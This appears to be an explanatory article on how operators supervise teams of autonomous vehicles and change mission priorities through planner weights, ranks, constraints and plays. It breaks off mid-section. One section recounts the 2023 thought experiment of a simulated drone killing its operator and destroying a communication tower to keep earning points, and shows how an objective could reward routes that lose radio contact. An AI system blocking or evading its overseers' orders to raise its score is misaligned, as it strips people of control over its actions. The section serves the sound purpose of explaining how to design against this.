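# Human Authority over Missions of Several Autonomous Vehicles: Changing Priorities and Objectives in Mid-Mission

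## The parts of a mission in which one person directs several autonomous vehicles

During a mission, one person, the operator, can direct several uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles at once, provided that the vehicles plan and act largely on their own. The operator usually passes on the orders of a commander, who may be a single officer or a whole headquarters. The planner is the software, on the ground or on board, that assigns tasks to the vehicles and sets their timing and routes. Orders change while the vehicles are out, and a site that mattered little at take-off may matter most half an hour later. The operator's authority then depends on whether a new order changes what the vehicles do, and on which decisions the planner may make without the operator's approval.

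### Supervisory control

Engineers call the operator's work supervisory control. The Committee on Human Factors of the US National Research Council, which held a workshop on the subject in 1983, traced the name to a comparison with supervising staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. In supervisory control, a computer does the work of the staff. In the strict sense, the computer also closes a control loop, sensing the effects of its actions and correcting them without a new command each time. An aircraft's computer does this when it holds altitude through a gust while the operator reads a message.

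The committee described the operator's work as a cycle of five steps. The operator plans, which includes setting subgoals, then instructs the computer, monitors it and makes small adjustments as it carries out the instructions, intervenes if the automatic system has to be overruled, and learns from the experience to plan better. The cycle has three feedback loops. Adjustments during monitoring follow each other quickly, an intervention leads to new instructions after a moderate delay, and lessons reach the planning step only after a long delay. A change of priority in mid-mission belongs to the middle loop, since the operator interrupts a running plan and gives the planner new instructions.

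A remote pilot, by contrast, flies one aircraft from the ground with stick and rudder controls and has to attend to it all the time. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller calls this direct control and distinguishes it from delegation, in which a supervisor sets the agenda, broadly or in detail, and leaves the subordinate some authority over how to carry it out. There is also an intermediate form of control. By 2011, according to Cummings, How and colleagues in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, operators routinely clicked a place on a map and left the aircraft to work out how to get there. The operator no longer steers the aircraft but still commands one vehicle at a time.

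Supervision needs a person's attention only now and then, so one person can supervise many vehicles. Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues (2002), in *Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System*, argued that it makes no sense for an operator to constantly monitor the altitude and heading of more than one or two vehicles, let alone control them with a joystick. They wanted the operator to focus instead on the mission's goals and risks, signs of enemy deception, and information that the software cannot represent.

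The committee accepted that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in such a system, and might not be able to weigh all the relevant facts even with access to them. The operator's situation awareness, or understanding of what is happening and what will happen next, therefore depends heavily on what the computer selects for display. The committee thought the display should ideally give all the information that a decision needs and no more, draw attention to failures, and at least show the likely results of each course of action.

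### Why militaries and civil users want fewer operators

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues noted in 2012 that uncrewed vehicles typically required several operators each, often more than a comparable crewed vehicle. This raised the cost of training and operations and made it hard to meet the growing demand for flights. For armed forces, having one person direct several vehicles offers a further advantage that Reising and Taylor describe as force multiplication, in which the same number of people achieve more. Civil users also have to pay and train crews to fly uncrewed aircraft over forest fires and wildlife, inspect bridges, and support police and rescue teams.

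In the early 2000s the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) worked on this problem in a programme called Mixed-Initiative Control of Automa-Teams (MICA). "Mixed initiative" means that the person and the computer both contribute to the plan. *Mixed-Initiative Control of Autonomous Unmanned Units Under Uncertainty* (Thrun, Gordon and colleagues, 2006) reports on the part of the programme led by Carnegie Mellon University. According to its abstract, the aim was for one person to control five or more vehicles, instead of two to four people controlling each one. The introduction gives a more ambitious aim, to go from five or more people per vehicle to tens of vehicles per operator. Whitlow and colleagues, who worked on another part of MICA, were designing for up to thirty aircraft. The Carnegie Mellon team built a planner that took in the operator's constraints during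 the mission and replanned around them. They demonstrated it in a laboratory and on the programme's simulation platform.

In 2013, having one person direct several vehicles was still mostly a plan. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, described a US Defense Department vision in which one supervisor and a set of automated tools would do the work of two or three people, for several vehicles at once. They also pointed out that the Predator drone's Multi-Aircraft Capability, an earlier attempt to give each operator more vehicles, had had limited success, and that existing control stations already had difficulty supporting a single vehicle.

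### Goals, priorities, constraints and routes

A hypothetical mission helps distinguish the different instructions an operator may want to give the vehicles. One operator directs two unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, A and B, which must photograph three sites, S1, S2 and S3. The planner has assigned S1 and then S3 to aircraft A, and S2 to aircraft B. While both aircraft are in the air, the commander sends word that S3 now matters most.

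The operator could turn this message into several kinds of instruction. Miller sorts them by what the subordinate has to do in response:

- A **goal** is a state of the world that the operator wants, such as having photographs of S3. The vehicles may reach it by any available means, and must report if they cannot.
- A **plan** is a series of actions, which the vehicles follow whatever comes of it. A route, with its turning points in order, is a very detailed plan.
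- A **constraint** names something to avoid, for example a valley that the aircraft must stay out of. Miller also has a positive version, the stipulation, which names something that the plan must include, such as a rendezvous point.
- A **priority** states how much better one outcome is than another. Miller's term for a set of such statements is a policy.

The commander's message is a priority, which matters only when one objective must give way to another. If A and B have enough fuel and daylight for all three sites, and the order in which the pictures arrive doesn't matter, raising S3 may change nothing. If they can reach only two sites, the priority determines which one they drop. A priority also carries different reporting duties, which can surprise operators. In Miller's scheme, a subordinate must report when it cannot achieve a goal, follow a plan or respect a constraint. Under a priority,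 it only has to do as well as it can, so an operator who raises S3 and says no more may not hear that S3 was missed.

An operator who draws a route on the map from vehicle A to S3 knows exactly what A is meant to do, but prevents the planner from choosing vehicle B, which might get there sooner.

Miller's constraints bind the vehicles only "if possible". Planners also use hard constraints, which a plan must meet however good it is otherwise. The usual example is having enough fuel to return to base.

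### A real system: OPS-USERS

OPS-USERS is a test bed from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Aurora Flight Sciences. The name stands for Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance, where "UxV" means an uncrewed vehicle of any type. The experiments ran in simulation, although people have also used the same displays to operate small air and ground vehicles in real time. The operator had four vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. Their mission was to search an area for moving targets, track the ones they found and destroy any that were hostile.

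The operator worked at a map display with icons for the vehicles, targets and search areas, a timeline, and a chat window to a simulated command centre. The centre sent orders through the chat window, including permission to fire and changes in target priority.

A program that Cummings and colleagues call the central mission manager ran in the ground station, behind the display. It held its own copy of the task planner, so the operator could try out a change before sending anything to the vehicles. When it found a plan predicted to be 10 per cent better than the current one (5 per cent in the later version that Clare and colleagues used), a button turned green and flashed. The operator could then open a screen that compared the current schedule, the proposed one and a working copy, and could drag a missing task into the working copy to see what would happen. If the vehicles lacked the time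 or fuel, or higher-priority tasks left no room, the task popped back out. No plan went to the vehicles until the operator had approved it.

The vehicles received a list of tasks, none of them assigned to a particular vehicle. Each vehicle carried a processor with its own planning module, and the modules divided the tasks among themselves by a kind of auction. Once a second, they exchanged positions, intended paths and estimates of where the targets were. Two vehicles could swap tasks without consulting anyone on the ground, which was faster than waiting for a person to decide.

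The operator also contributed to the search. The computation needed to plan a search path grows exponentially with the path's length, so the modules planned only four waypoints ahead and were liable to search nearby ground while leaving a distant corner unsearched. An operator who suspected that targets were hiding in that corner could mark it as a search task, and the vehicles then had to redivide the work to cover it.

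Put together, the accounts by Cummings and colleagues and by Clare and colleagues give this division of decisions:

| Decision | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Whether a target is hostile, friendly or unknown | The operator alone |
| Whether to launch a weapon | The operator alone |
| Which tasks belong in the plan | Shared: the planner proposed; the operator accepted, changed or rejected |
| Where to search | Shared: the vehicles chose search paths; the operator could add areas |
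| Which vehicle does which task, and by what path | The vehicles |
| When to refuel | The planner, without asking |
| Whether a vehicle with time to spare searches or circles | The operator, for each vehicle, before the mission |

The operator could never task a single vehicle directly. Cummings and colleagues argue that this restriction is essential for one person to control several vehicles, because it keeps the workload down and saves the operator's attention for decisions that need knowledge and judgment. In the invented mission, an operator with such a system could raise the priority of S3 but could not order A to go there. In practice, the operator could still choose the vehicle indirectly in one case. Only one of the four vehicles carried weapons, so an operator who created a task to circle over a point with the armed aircraft was in effect choosing that vehicle.

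The rule also makes it harder to work around a vehicle that may be faulty. If the operator suspects that B's camera has fogged over, the sensible choice is to send A to the site that matters, but a system that accepts only tasks gives the operator no direct way to say so. OPS-USERS was weak here because its planner did not allow for uncertainty about the vehicles' health or abilities, and the experiment by Cummings and colleagues assumed that nothing could destroy them. By contrast, Miller's Playbook, an interface for planning missions of armed uncrewed aircraft, let the user pick particular aircraft for a mission or leave the choice to the software.

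### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about autonomous systems often describe the human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop takes a direct part in a process, while a human on the loop oversees one that otherwise runs by itself, which is roughly how DiNapoli (2026) sums up common usage in *The End of the Loop*. *Principles into Practice* defines "in the loop" more strictly, to mean that the system needs human input at every stage. It defines "on the loop" to mean that the person monitors the system and can step in.

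The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" have a narrower sense when applied to weapons. In the American usage set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected, while a human on the loop can watch the weapon's engagements and halt them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) warns that some weapons with a person on the loop are supervised so little that they are in effect out of the loop, acting without any human involvement. Likewise, an operator of unarmed aircraft who has two seconds to object to a new route while busy with something else is not usefully supervising the change.

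Cummings and colleagues describe OPS-USERS as a system with a human on the loop, but the operator was in the loop for some decisions, since the vehicles could not start a new plan or fire until the operator agreed. When two vehicles swapped tasks, the operator was at most on the loop. These terms fit individual kinds of decision much better than whole systems, so designers use authority levels, which are settings that specify whether the vehicles may make each kind of decision alone, only with approval, or not at all.

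### The path of a change

In the invented mission, the news that S3 now matters most has to pass through a chain of steps before either aircraft behaves differently:

1. The commander's message reaches the operator, who has to notice it and understand what it alters.
2. The operator states the change through the display, perhaps as a new rank for S3, perhaps as a deadline or an extra task.
3. The planner turns that statement into numbers in its objective function, the formula by which it scores a plan, or into a hard constraint.
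4. The ground station works out a new plan and, if the authority level requires it, waits for the operator's approval.
5. The radio link carries the change to A and B, or to only one of them.
6. The aircraft divide the three sites between them again.
7. One of them turns towards S3, and its reports allow the operator to check that the order has had its effect.

The change can go wrong at any of these steps or come too late. A radar unknown at take-off may begin to track A while the operator is still reading the commander's message. The authority level then determines whether A may turn away by itself. An operator directing ten aircraft instead of two has more to watch and less time for each decision. If the aircraft carried weapons, law and policy would also limit which of these steps the operator could leave to software.

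## Turning goals and priorities into numbers

A planner compares plans by their scores, so an order making S3 the top priority has no effect until the operator or the software turns it into a number or a condition. How they encode the order matters as much as the size of the number. Depending on how the objective function combines weights, times and risks, the same order may turn an aircraft around at once, change only which site it leaves out at the end, or do nothing.

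### Weighted sums

The simplest objective function multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

The quantities q might be the number of sites photographed, the area searched and the fuel saved. If they are costs, such as minutes and litres, the planner minimizes the total instead of maximizing it. The weights w act as exchange rates. If a photographed site has weight 10 and a tracked target has weight 4, the planner will give up one photograph to track three targets, but not to track two.

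Time, fuel and targets are measured in different units, so the designer has to make them comparable. Clare and colleagues used five unitless quantities in their version of OPS-USERS: area coverage, search and loiter tasks, target tracking, destruction of hostile targets, and fuel efficiency. The tracking quantity, for example, compares the number of targets that a plan tracks with the number available. If this quantity is a plain fraction, tracking one more target adds 0.5 when the vehicles know of two targets but only 0.1 when they know of ten, so each target counts for a fifth as much even though the weight on tracking is the same.

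The weights also influence decisions on board the vehicles. Each vehicle in OPS-USERS bids for a task according to how much the task would improve the score of its own plan. The bidding algorithm comes from *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009).

Weighted sums can't reach some reasonable compromises. Suppose an aircraft has three routes to a site:

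| Route | Minutes | Exposure to enemy radar |
|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 30 |
| South | 30 | 10 |
| Middle | 22 | 22 |

Neither of the other routes is better than the middle one on both time and exposure, and many operators would choose it. But no pair of weights will select it. If the two weights add up to 1, the middle route's weighted total is always 22, while the lower of the other two totals is never above 20. An operator who gradually shifts weight from time to exposure will see the plan jump from the north route to the south route.

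Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* that, among the plans that no other plan beats outright, a weighted sum finds only those on the convex hull. Here the hull is the straight line between north and south on a graph of the two costs. The middle route lies above that line, so a weighted sum never selects it. A planner can avoid this problem if it scores each route by its largest weighted cost instead of the sum. With equal weights, the middle route then scores 22 and the others 30. But with this method, according to Razzaq and colleagues, it is hard to tell which weights will produce a particular trade-off.

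### Rewards that decay with time

If the score only counts finished tasks, a photograph taken after five minutes is worth the same as one taken after an hour. To favour early results, a planner can reduce the reward as time passes:

score = w × λᵗ

Here t is the number of minutes needed to reach the site, and λ is a number slightly below 1. With λ = 0.97, the reward shrinks by 3 per cent each minute and halves in about 23 minutes.

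Suppose the commander considers site X more important than site Y, but X is much further away:

| Site | Weight | Minutes away | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 30 | 10 × 0.97³⁰ = 4.0 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 6 × 0.97⁵ = 5.2 |

If the aircraft can visit only one site, the planner sends it to Y. The extra 25 minutes divide X's reward by about 2.14, so the planner would choose X only if its weight were at least about 13 (6 × 2.14 = 12.8). Raising the weight from 10 to 12 would not change the plan.

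The threshold is much higher if the aircraft can visit both sites. Suppose flying via Y brings the aircraft to X after 33 minutes instead of 30. Visiting Y first scores 8.8, while flying straight to X and returning to Y at minute 58 scores 5.0. X would need a weight of about 118 to come first, because the detour adds only three minutes of decay to its reward. Most operators would probably accept that detour, but not one who knew that the convoy at X would leave after 31 minutes. This formula cannot express such a deadline, because the reward falls smoothly through minute 31.

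The decay rate also affects which site ranks first. With λ = 0.99, X scores 7.4 and Y scores 5.7, so X ranks first with its original weight. If the display shows the weights but not the decay rate, the operator cannot tell from the screen which site will rank first.

### Costs for risk and fuel

A planner can subtract the dangers and expenses of a plan from its reward:

score = reward − k × p − m × f

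In this formula, p is the probability of losing the aircraft, f is the fuel it burns, and k and m are the points deducted for a lost aircraft and for each unit of fuel. Suppose a missile battery on the way to X has a 10 per cent chance of bringing the aircraft down, and the designer has set k at 50. The risk then deducts 5 points, which is more than X's reward of 4.0. Even without counting fuel, the planner leaves out X, the most important site, and the aircraft may stay idle.

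Raising X's weight to 13 increases its reward to 5.2, just enough to outweigh the risk, so the aircraft now flies past the battery. The operator may only have wanted X to come before Y, but the higher weight also led the planner to choose a riskier route. To avoid this, the operator needs a separate limit on risk, or at least a display of the new plan's risk before approval.

The risk term can be a score on a chosen scale rather than a probability. *Extending QGroundControl for automated mission planning of UAVs* (Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho, 2024) adds a planner to a widely used open-source ground-station program. The operator sets two heights above the ground. The risk is 100 per cent at the lower height and zero above the higher one. The program uses similar scales for fuel use, the distance between aircraft and the time spent outside the ground station's coverage. These percentages help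 to rank plans, but a 40 per cent risk from low flying doesn't mean a 40 per cent chance of a crash, and it isn't necessarily as serious as a 40 per cent risk from high fuel use.

A penalty on fuel use can also change how the vehicles move. In OPS-USERS, selecting fuel efficiency made them travel more slowly, closer to cruising speed than top speed, so they had to refuel less often.

### Priority classes

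Adding up rewards lets many minor tasks outweigh an important one. Three tasks of weight 4 score 12 together, so a planner that has to choose between them and one task of weight 10 drops the latter. This is correct if the commander meant that the important task is worth two and a half ordinary ones, but wrong if the commander meant that it comes before any number of them.

Priority classes express this stricter meaning. The planner compares two plans by their totals in the highest class, and compares the next class only if those totals are equal. With the important task in class 1 and the others in class 2, one plan scores (10, 0) and the other (0, 12). The planner chooses the first plan because 10 is more than 0, without comparing the class 2 totals. Mathematicians call this lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by first letter, then by second. *Multi-Objective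 Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025) gives the example of putting safety before energy use when robots work near people.

*Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a common way to solve such a problem, which is to optimise one class at a time. The planner finds the best result for class 1 and turns it into a constraint. It then looks for the best result in class 2 among the plans that meet the constraint, and so on down the list.

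Weights can sometimes produce the same ranking. Razzaq and colleagues give a formula for costs that are whole numbers no larger than M. With N classes, class i gets the weight (M + 1)ᴺ⁻ⁱ. The same method works for counting finished tasks. With three classes and at most nine tasks in each, the weights are 100, 10 and 1, so each digit of the total is the number of tasks finished in one class. One task in the top class scores 100, while nine tasks in each of the lower classes score only 99. But the weights depend on the limit of nine. If the vehicles discover new targets and class 2 grows to eleven tasks, finishing all eleven scores 110, more than one task in the top class. The display may not warn the operator that the ranking no longer holds.

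Razzaq and colleagues prove that no single score can reproduce a strict ranking of objectives when the quantities vary continuously, as distance and exposure do. A standard argument uses two quantities, exposure and time, where time matters only between plans with equal exposure. At every level of exposure, a plan that takes no time must score higher than one that takes a minute, which leaves a gap between the two scores. These gaps can't overlap, because a plan with lower exposure must score higher whatever the times are. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of exposure. This is impossible, because fractions can be numbered one by one and a continuous scale has too many points for that.

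Software can round its measurements to whole numbers, but the weights grow quickly as classes are added. If a planner records each measurement in 72,000 steps, enough to cover two hours in tenths of a second, the totals for three classes fit within the range that the usual 64-bit floating-point format stores exactly. With four, the totals become too large for the computer to tell neighbouring values apart.

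Another problem with strictly ranking continuous quantities is that exact ties almost never occur. If class 1 contains X's decaying reward, the lower classes therefore have practically no influence. The detour via Y delays X by three minutes and reduces its reward from 4.0 to 3.7, so the planner rejects it, however valuable Y is. It would also reject a detour that delayed X by only three seconds.

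Razzaq and colleagues therefore treat results within a chosen tolerance of the best as equal. With a tolerance of 0.4, the planner would accept the detour to Y. This works well for two objectives, but can go badly wrong with three. Consider two plans, with a tolerance of 1 for both exposure and time:

| Plan | Exposure (class 1) | Minutes (class 2) | Litres of fuel (class 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10.0 | 8 | 2 |
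| B | 10.5 | 5 | 90 |

In strict order, L wins because it has the lowest exposure. With the tolerance, both plans pass the exposure test, and the planner then rejects L because B is three minutes faster. It never compares their fuel use, although B burns 45 times as much. The loss in the third class has no upper limit.

Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty*, tested teams of robots that rank their objectives differently in different conditions. Their simulated underwater robots put coral protection first near a reef and energy use first in a strong current. The robots take measurements together to find out which conditions apply, then plan with the matching ranking.

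The researchers ran 15 simulated cases with five robots and three objectives. Their ranked search found the best plan under the ranking every time, even when they cut the time limit from 120 seconds to 5. A version with large weights succeeded less often as the time limit became shorter, as did two methods that don't use the ranking during their search.

Some of the weighted version's failures could come from a poor value of M as well as from a slow search. Rustagi and colleagues didn't know in advance how large the costs would be, so they estimated M from 50 random routes in one case of each type and reused it for the others.

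In a trial with five physical robots, the team's full method planned in less than six seconds, while other combinations of methods took 40 to 120 seconds. Planning this fast would suit a change of ranking in mid-mission, but the experiments didn't include one because the conditions stayed the same once they were identified.

### Hard constraints

A hard constraint removes a plan from consideration instead of lowering its score:

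find the best score among plans with g ≤ b

The quantity g might be the fuel that an aircraft uses, and b the fuel on board minus a reserve. Such a limit suits physical facts, legal bans and deadlines, but it doesn't distinguish by degree. Exceeding it by one litre is as unacceptable as exceeding it by a hundred, and barely meeting it is as good as having plenty of fuel to spare. Designers therefore often combine a limit with a penalty on fuel use, so that the planner saves fuel even when it has enough.

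Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho let the operator set upper limits on the mission's total time, cost, flight time, fuel and distance. The planner rejects every plan that exceeds any of these limits. The operator also rates the importance of each quantity on a five-step scale from very low to very high, and the planner uses these ratings as weights to rank the remaining plans. The ranking depends on how far a plan falls short both overall and on its worst single quantity.

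Hard constraints can also leave the planner with no plan. In one test, Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho gave three aircraft six objectives, some of them outside the ground station's range. The planner returned no plan, but it listed the constraints that candidate plans had broken most often. The main one was time outside coverage, and fuel was also a possible problem. Before take-off, an operator can use this information to change the mission. If planning fails in mid-mission, the aircraft keep burning fuel while the operator looks for a limit to relax. The system then needs a fallback, such as continuing with the old plan if that is still safe.

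A limit on a running total also makes planning harder. Many route planners save time by keeping only the best partial route to each area. Razzaq and colleagues give the example of a narrow passage that every route must use. If the planner keeps only the shortest route to the passage, that route may have used up nearly all the permitted exposure. Every continuation then breaks the limit, although a longer, safer approach would have reached the goal within the limit. They solve this by keeping several partial routes with different trade-offs, which takes more computation.

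### Zero weights and forbidden actions

In the version of OPS-USERS with adjustable weights, a quantity got a weight of 1.0 when the operator selected it and 0.05 when the operator deselected it. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which got a weight of 0 when deselected. Clare and colleagues explain that this was meant to keep the planner from planning attacks without the operator's permission.

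Even a weight of 0.05 on destroying targets can lead to an attack if nothing else competes with it. Suppose two plans are identical except that in one of them the armed aircraft, which would otherwise be idle, attacks one of three hostile targets. If the planner scores destruction as the fraction of targets destroyed, the attack adds 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017, to the plan's score. That is enough for the planner to choose the plan with the attack. For searching or tracking, the same effect is useful because it gives spare vehicles something to do.

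With a weight of zero, the attack neither adds to the score nor subtracts from it. A plan that includes the attack may then tie with one that doesn't, and the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. An attack may also raise the score indirectly. In OPS-USERS, hostile targets kept other vehicles busy with tracking until the armed aircraft destroyed them. If the planning horizon is long enough, a plan with an attack could score higher on area coverage because the attack would free a vehicle to search.

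A hard constraint that excludes every plan with an attack prevents both problems. It can also stay in force when the operator changes other settings. With the zero weight, a single click could raise the value of attacks to 1.0, even if the rules of engagement did not allow them.

The operator had to approve every launch, so an unwanted attack in the plan would not by itself have led to a missile launch. The plan could still have sent the armed aircraft to the target and interrupted the operator with a request that the rules required them to refuse. This happened in the version with fixed weights, where all ten participants had to refuse at least one attack.

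### When the surroundings change

Weights that produced a good plan at take-off may produce a poor one later, even if the operator's wishes haven't changed. Shaikh and Goodrich (2018), in *When does a human replan?*, studied this problem for a single robot crossing terrain with moving enemies. The operator chooses a mixture of speed, stealth and efficiency. Each of these aims has a colour, and the colour of a route on the map shows how that route balances them.

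The program splits a route into segments and adds up their costs for each aim. For stealth, segments near an enemy cost more. It then scales each total to a number between 0, for the best candidate route, and 1, for the worst:

scaled cost = (cost − lowest cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost)

Suppose the operator wants to balance speed and stealth equally, and chooses a route with a scaled cost of 0.3 for each. The enemies then move closer, and the stealth cost rises to 0.9. The route on the map is the same, but it is now fast and exposed instead of balanced.

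To track this drift, the program measures the similarity between the intended balance and the actual one as the cosine of the angle between them. In this example, the cosine falls from 1 to about 0.89. When it falls below a set threshold, the program alerts the operator and shows a new route from the robot's current position, computed in less than two seconds. The operator can switch to the new route or keep the old one. The program also offers a new route at regular intervals, and whenever the new route would pass an obstacle on the opposite side from the old one.

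Because the drift alarm measures only the angle, it misses cases where both costs rise in the same proportion. If both double from 0.3 to 0.6, the route is worse in every respect, but the balance is still equal and the similarity is still 1, so the alarm would not go off. The regular prompts would eventually show the operator a better route. Shaikh and Goodrich had tried the prompts only in their own simulations and were still planning a user study, so it isn't clear which prompts would help people in practice.

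Replanning with the same weights corrects a route that has drifted, but it doesn't help if the weights never captured what the operator wanted. Suppose an operator treats one unit of exposure as equal to 1.5 minutes, and the planner picks the route with the lowest total. A short route with 20 minutes and 10 units scores 35, and a long one with 35 minutes and 2 units scores 38, so the planner picks the short one. If an enemy then doubles the exposure on the short route, its score rises to 50 and the planner switches to the long one. The aircraft now arrives 15 minutes later, even though the weights are the same. An operator who had accepted the weights because the first plan took 20 minutes wanted an early arrival, and should have set a time limit instead.

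### The 2023 story of the drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike and sometimes refused permission. In the story, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. After the story spread around the world, Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that it was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

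The thought experiment shows how an objective function can reward a drone for blocking its operator's orders. Suppose each destroyed site earns 10 points, and the operator forbids attacks on four sites out of ten. The drone can earn 60 points if the refusals reach it and 100 if they don't. Any action that blocks the refusals and loses fewer than 40 points will increase its score. With a penalty of 1,000 points for harming the operator, that action would lower the score, but the drone could still gain by destroying the communication tower that carries the refusals. Designers who rely on penalties would have to think of every such action in advance.

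The story is not evidence that any real system has behaved this way, or of how likely one is to do so. It also assumes the software can choose to attack the operator or the tower, and can predict that this would stop the refusals. The planner in OPS-USERS had no such options. It assigned a fixed set of task types, and its score covered only the five quantities.

A less dramatic version could occur in an ordinary route planner. Suppose a standing order lets the vehicles attack without approval when they lose contact, and the planner can predict where the radio link will fail. A route behind a hill would then score higher than one in the open, because the operator's refusal could not reach the aircraft there. Designers can prevent this by forbidding attacks without approval even when the link is down, so that losing contact never raises a route's score. A limit on time outside radio coverage,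 like the one in Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho's planner, would also help keep the aircraft within the operator's reach.

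## How an operator states a change of priority

Few operators think of priorities as numerical weights. Hanson and colleagues, whose work Clare and colleagues summarize, paired people with an algorithm for scheduling several uncrewed aircraft. The people thought mostly about overall goals and tactics and less about optimizing numbers, and they wanted to know why the algorithm recommended one plan over another. An operator who hears that S3 now matters most is also thinking about goals, but has to give the display a more exact instruction. Depending on the system, that instruction may be a new rank for one task, a new set of weights, a prepared plan with a short name, or an ordinary sentence.

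### Adding and ranking tasks

The most direct method is to edit the list of tasks. In OPS-USERS, the operator gave each newly identified target a high, medium or low priority and could add search tasks on the map. The original planner fit in as many tasks as it could, giving more weight to those with higher priority. With such a system, the operator of aircraft A and B would raise S3 from medium to high and leave S1 and S2 unchanged.

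This changes one priority and leaves the rest of the mission as it was, but it becomes laborious when an order covers many tasks. To carry out "track everything you have found", the operator would have to raise the priority of each target in turn, including any that the vehicles find later. With only three levels, tasks also soon have to share one. If S1 and S2 already have high priority, raising S3 to high only makes it their equal, and the operator has to lower the other two to put it first.

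Another setting can cancel the change. In the version of OPS-USERS with adjustable weights, the vehicles ignored the operator's search tasks whenever area coverage had priority, and followed their own search pattern. If the operator marked a suspicious corner of the map, they might not go there.

### Changing the weights

A new weight applies to every task of one kind, including tasks that don't exist yet. That suits an order such as "stop tracking and look for new targets", which the operator can carry out with a click or two. For the message about S3, the operator would still have to rank that site separately, because a higher weight on photography raises all three sites together.

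People also find it hard to choose a number. Clare and colleagues let operators only switch each quantity on or off, because people who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little. Operators therefore cannot mark an aim as second or third in importance, and Clare and colleagues suggest ranks or a three-step scale for future versions. They also describe an earlier resource allocation tool in which users picked and ranked criteria and the software adjusted the weights to match. Its users needed far fewer steps than people who planned more manually and performed about as well, but they did not have to decide within seconds.

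Howe and colleagues doubted that a formula written in advance could capture everything a user wants. They built a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network, which could not always satisfy every request. The scheduler recommended plans that broke some constraints, and the user chose one and repaired it by hand, for example to fit in an emergency request. The researchers argued that people do not judge a plan simply by adding up fixed values, and that users often have information the software lacks. If so, operators need a way to edit a plan even when they can set the weights.

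### Calling a play

In American football, the quarterback calls the name of a play and the other ten players know what to do. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applied this idea to uncrewed aircraft as part of DARPA's MICA programme. A play has a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it, and the operator and the software share this definition.

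The definitions form a tree of tasks. In one example, a ground attack always consists of flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defences with artillery support, a decoy or an additional attack. The operator selects a play and fills in its details. The prototype's "airfield denial" play needed a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.

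The operator could then press a button to have the software finish the plan. It broke each task into smaller ones until it reached steps that the aircraft's control software could execute, while tracking deadlines and resources. It could also grey out options that earlier choices had made impossible. If it could not complete the plan as specified, it had to report why.

Miller and colleagues describe a trade-off between speed and precision. A pilot who orders an uncrewed wingman to "reconnoitre" an area needs only a moment to start a complicated series of actions, but leaves the route and the speed to the aircraft. With more time, an operator can go further down the tree, choose between subtasks, and require or forbid particular methods or aircraft. The 2002 prototype was for planning on the ground, where there is usually more time, but Miller and colleagues expected a modified version to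 work in flight.

Clare and colleagues acknowledge that Playbook worked in an experimental setting, but think that choosing from predetermined plays may be too limiting when events are unpredictable. This objection applies more to quick calls in flight than to detailed planning, where an operator can assemble something new from existing parts. But users of the prototype could not yet define a new top-level play, so an order that matched none of the three available plays would have been hard to express.

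A play is also an awkward way to state a priority. If the operator calls "reconnoitre S3" while A and B are on their way to S1 and S2, the play specifies what to do at S3 but not which of the other sites to give up. To choose that site, the software still needs ranks or weights, or has to prompt the operator.

### Seeing the consequences first

With all these methods, the operator can misjudge what a change will do. A "what if" preview shows the resulting plan while the old one is still running. In OPS-USERS, the comparison screen showed the current, proposed and working schedules as coloured shapes. The upper half of each shape showed how much of the map the vehicles would search, and bars below it showed what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would carry out. The working schedule's shape changed each time the operator managed to add a task.

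In the invented mission, the operator could try adding S3 and see that the plan leaves out S2, which is much easier than working out the effect from the weights. But a preview shows only the effects its designers chose to include. The shapes on this screen summarized area and task shares, so they would not show that the new route passes closer to a radar. The OPS-USERS preview was also a forecast of how the vehicles would bid for the tasks, some of which they could later swap.

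When an operator previews new weights, comparing the current plan with the new one helps only if the software scores both with the same weights. Suppose the current plan tracks every known target and scores 1.0 with all the weight on tracking. The operator moves the weight to area coverage, and the best new plan covers 60 per cent of the area and scores 0.6. This looks like a loss on a graph, but the old plan might cover only 30 per cent of the area, which would score 0.3 under the new weights.

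### An experiment with fixed and adjustable weights

Clare and colleagues tested what happens when operators can change the objective function during a mission. They recruited 30 people, mostly students, with an average age of 21, and gave ten of them each version of OPS-USERS:

- **Fixed weights:** the operator could add and rank tasks but could not change the objective function.
- **Single choice:** the operator could select one of the planner's five quantities, such as area coverage or target tracking, and all the others dropped to their lowest weight.
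- **Free combination:** the operator could select any of the five quantities, which then all had the same weight.

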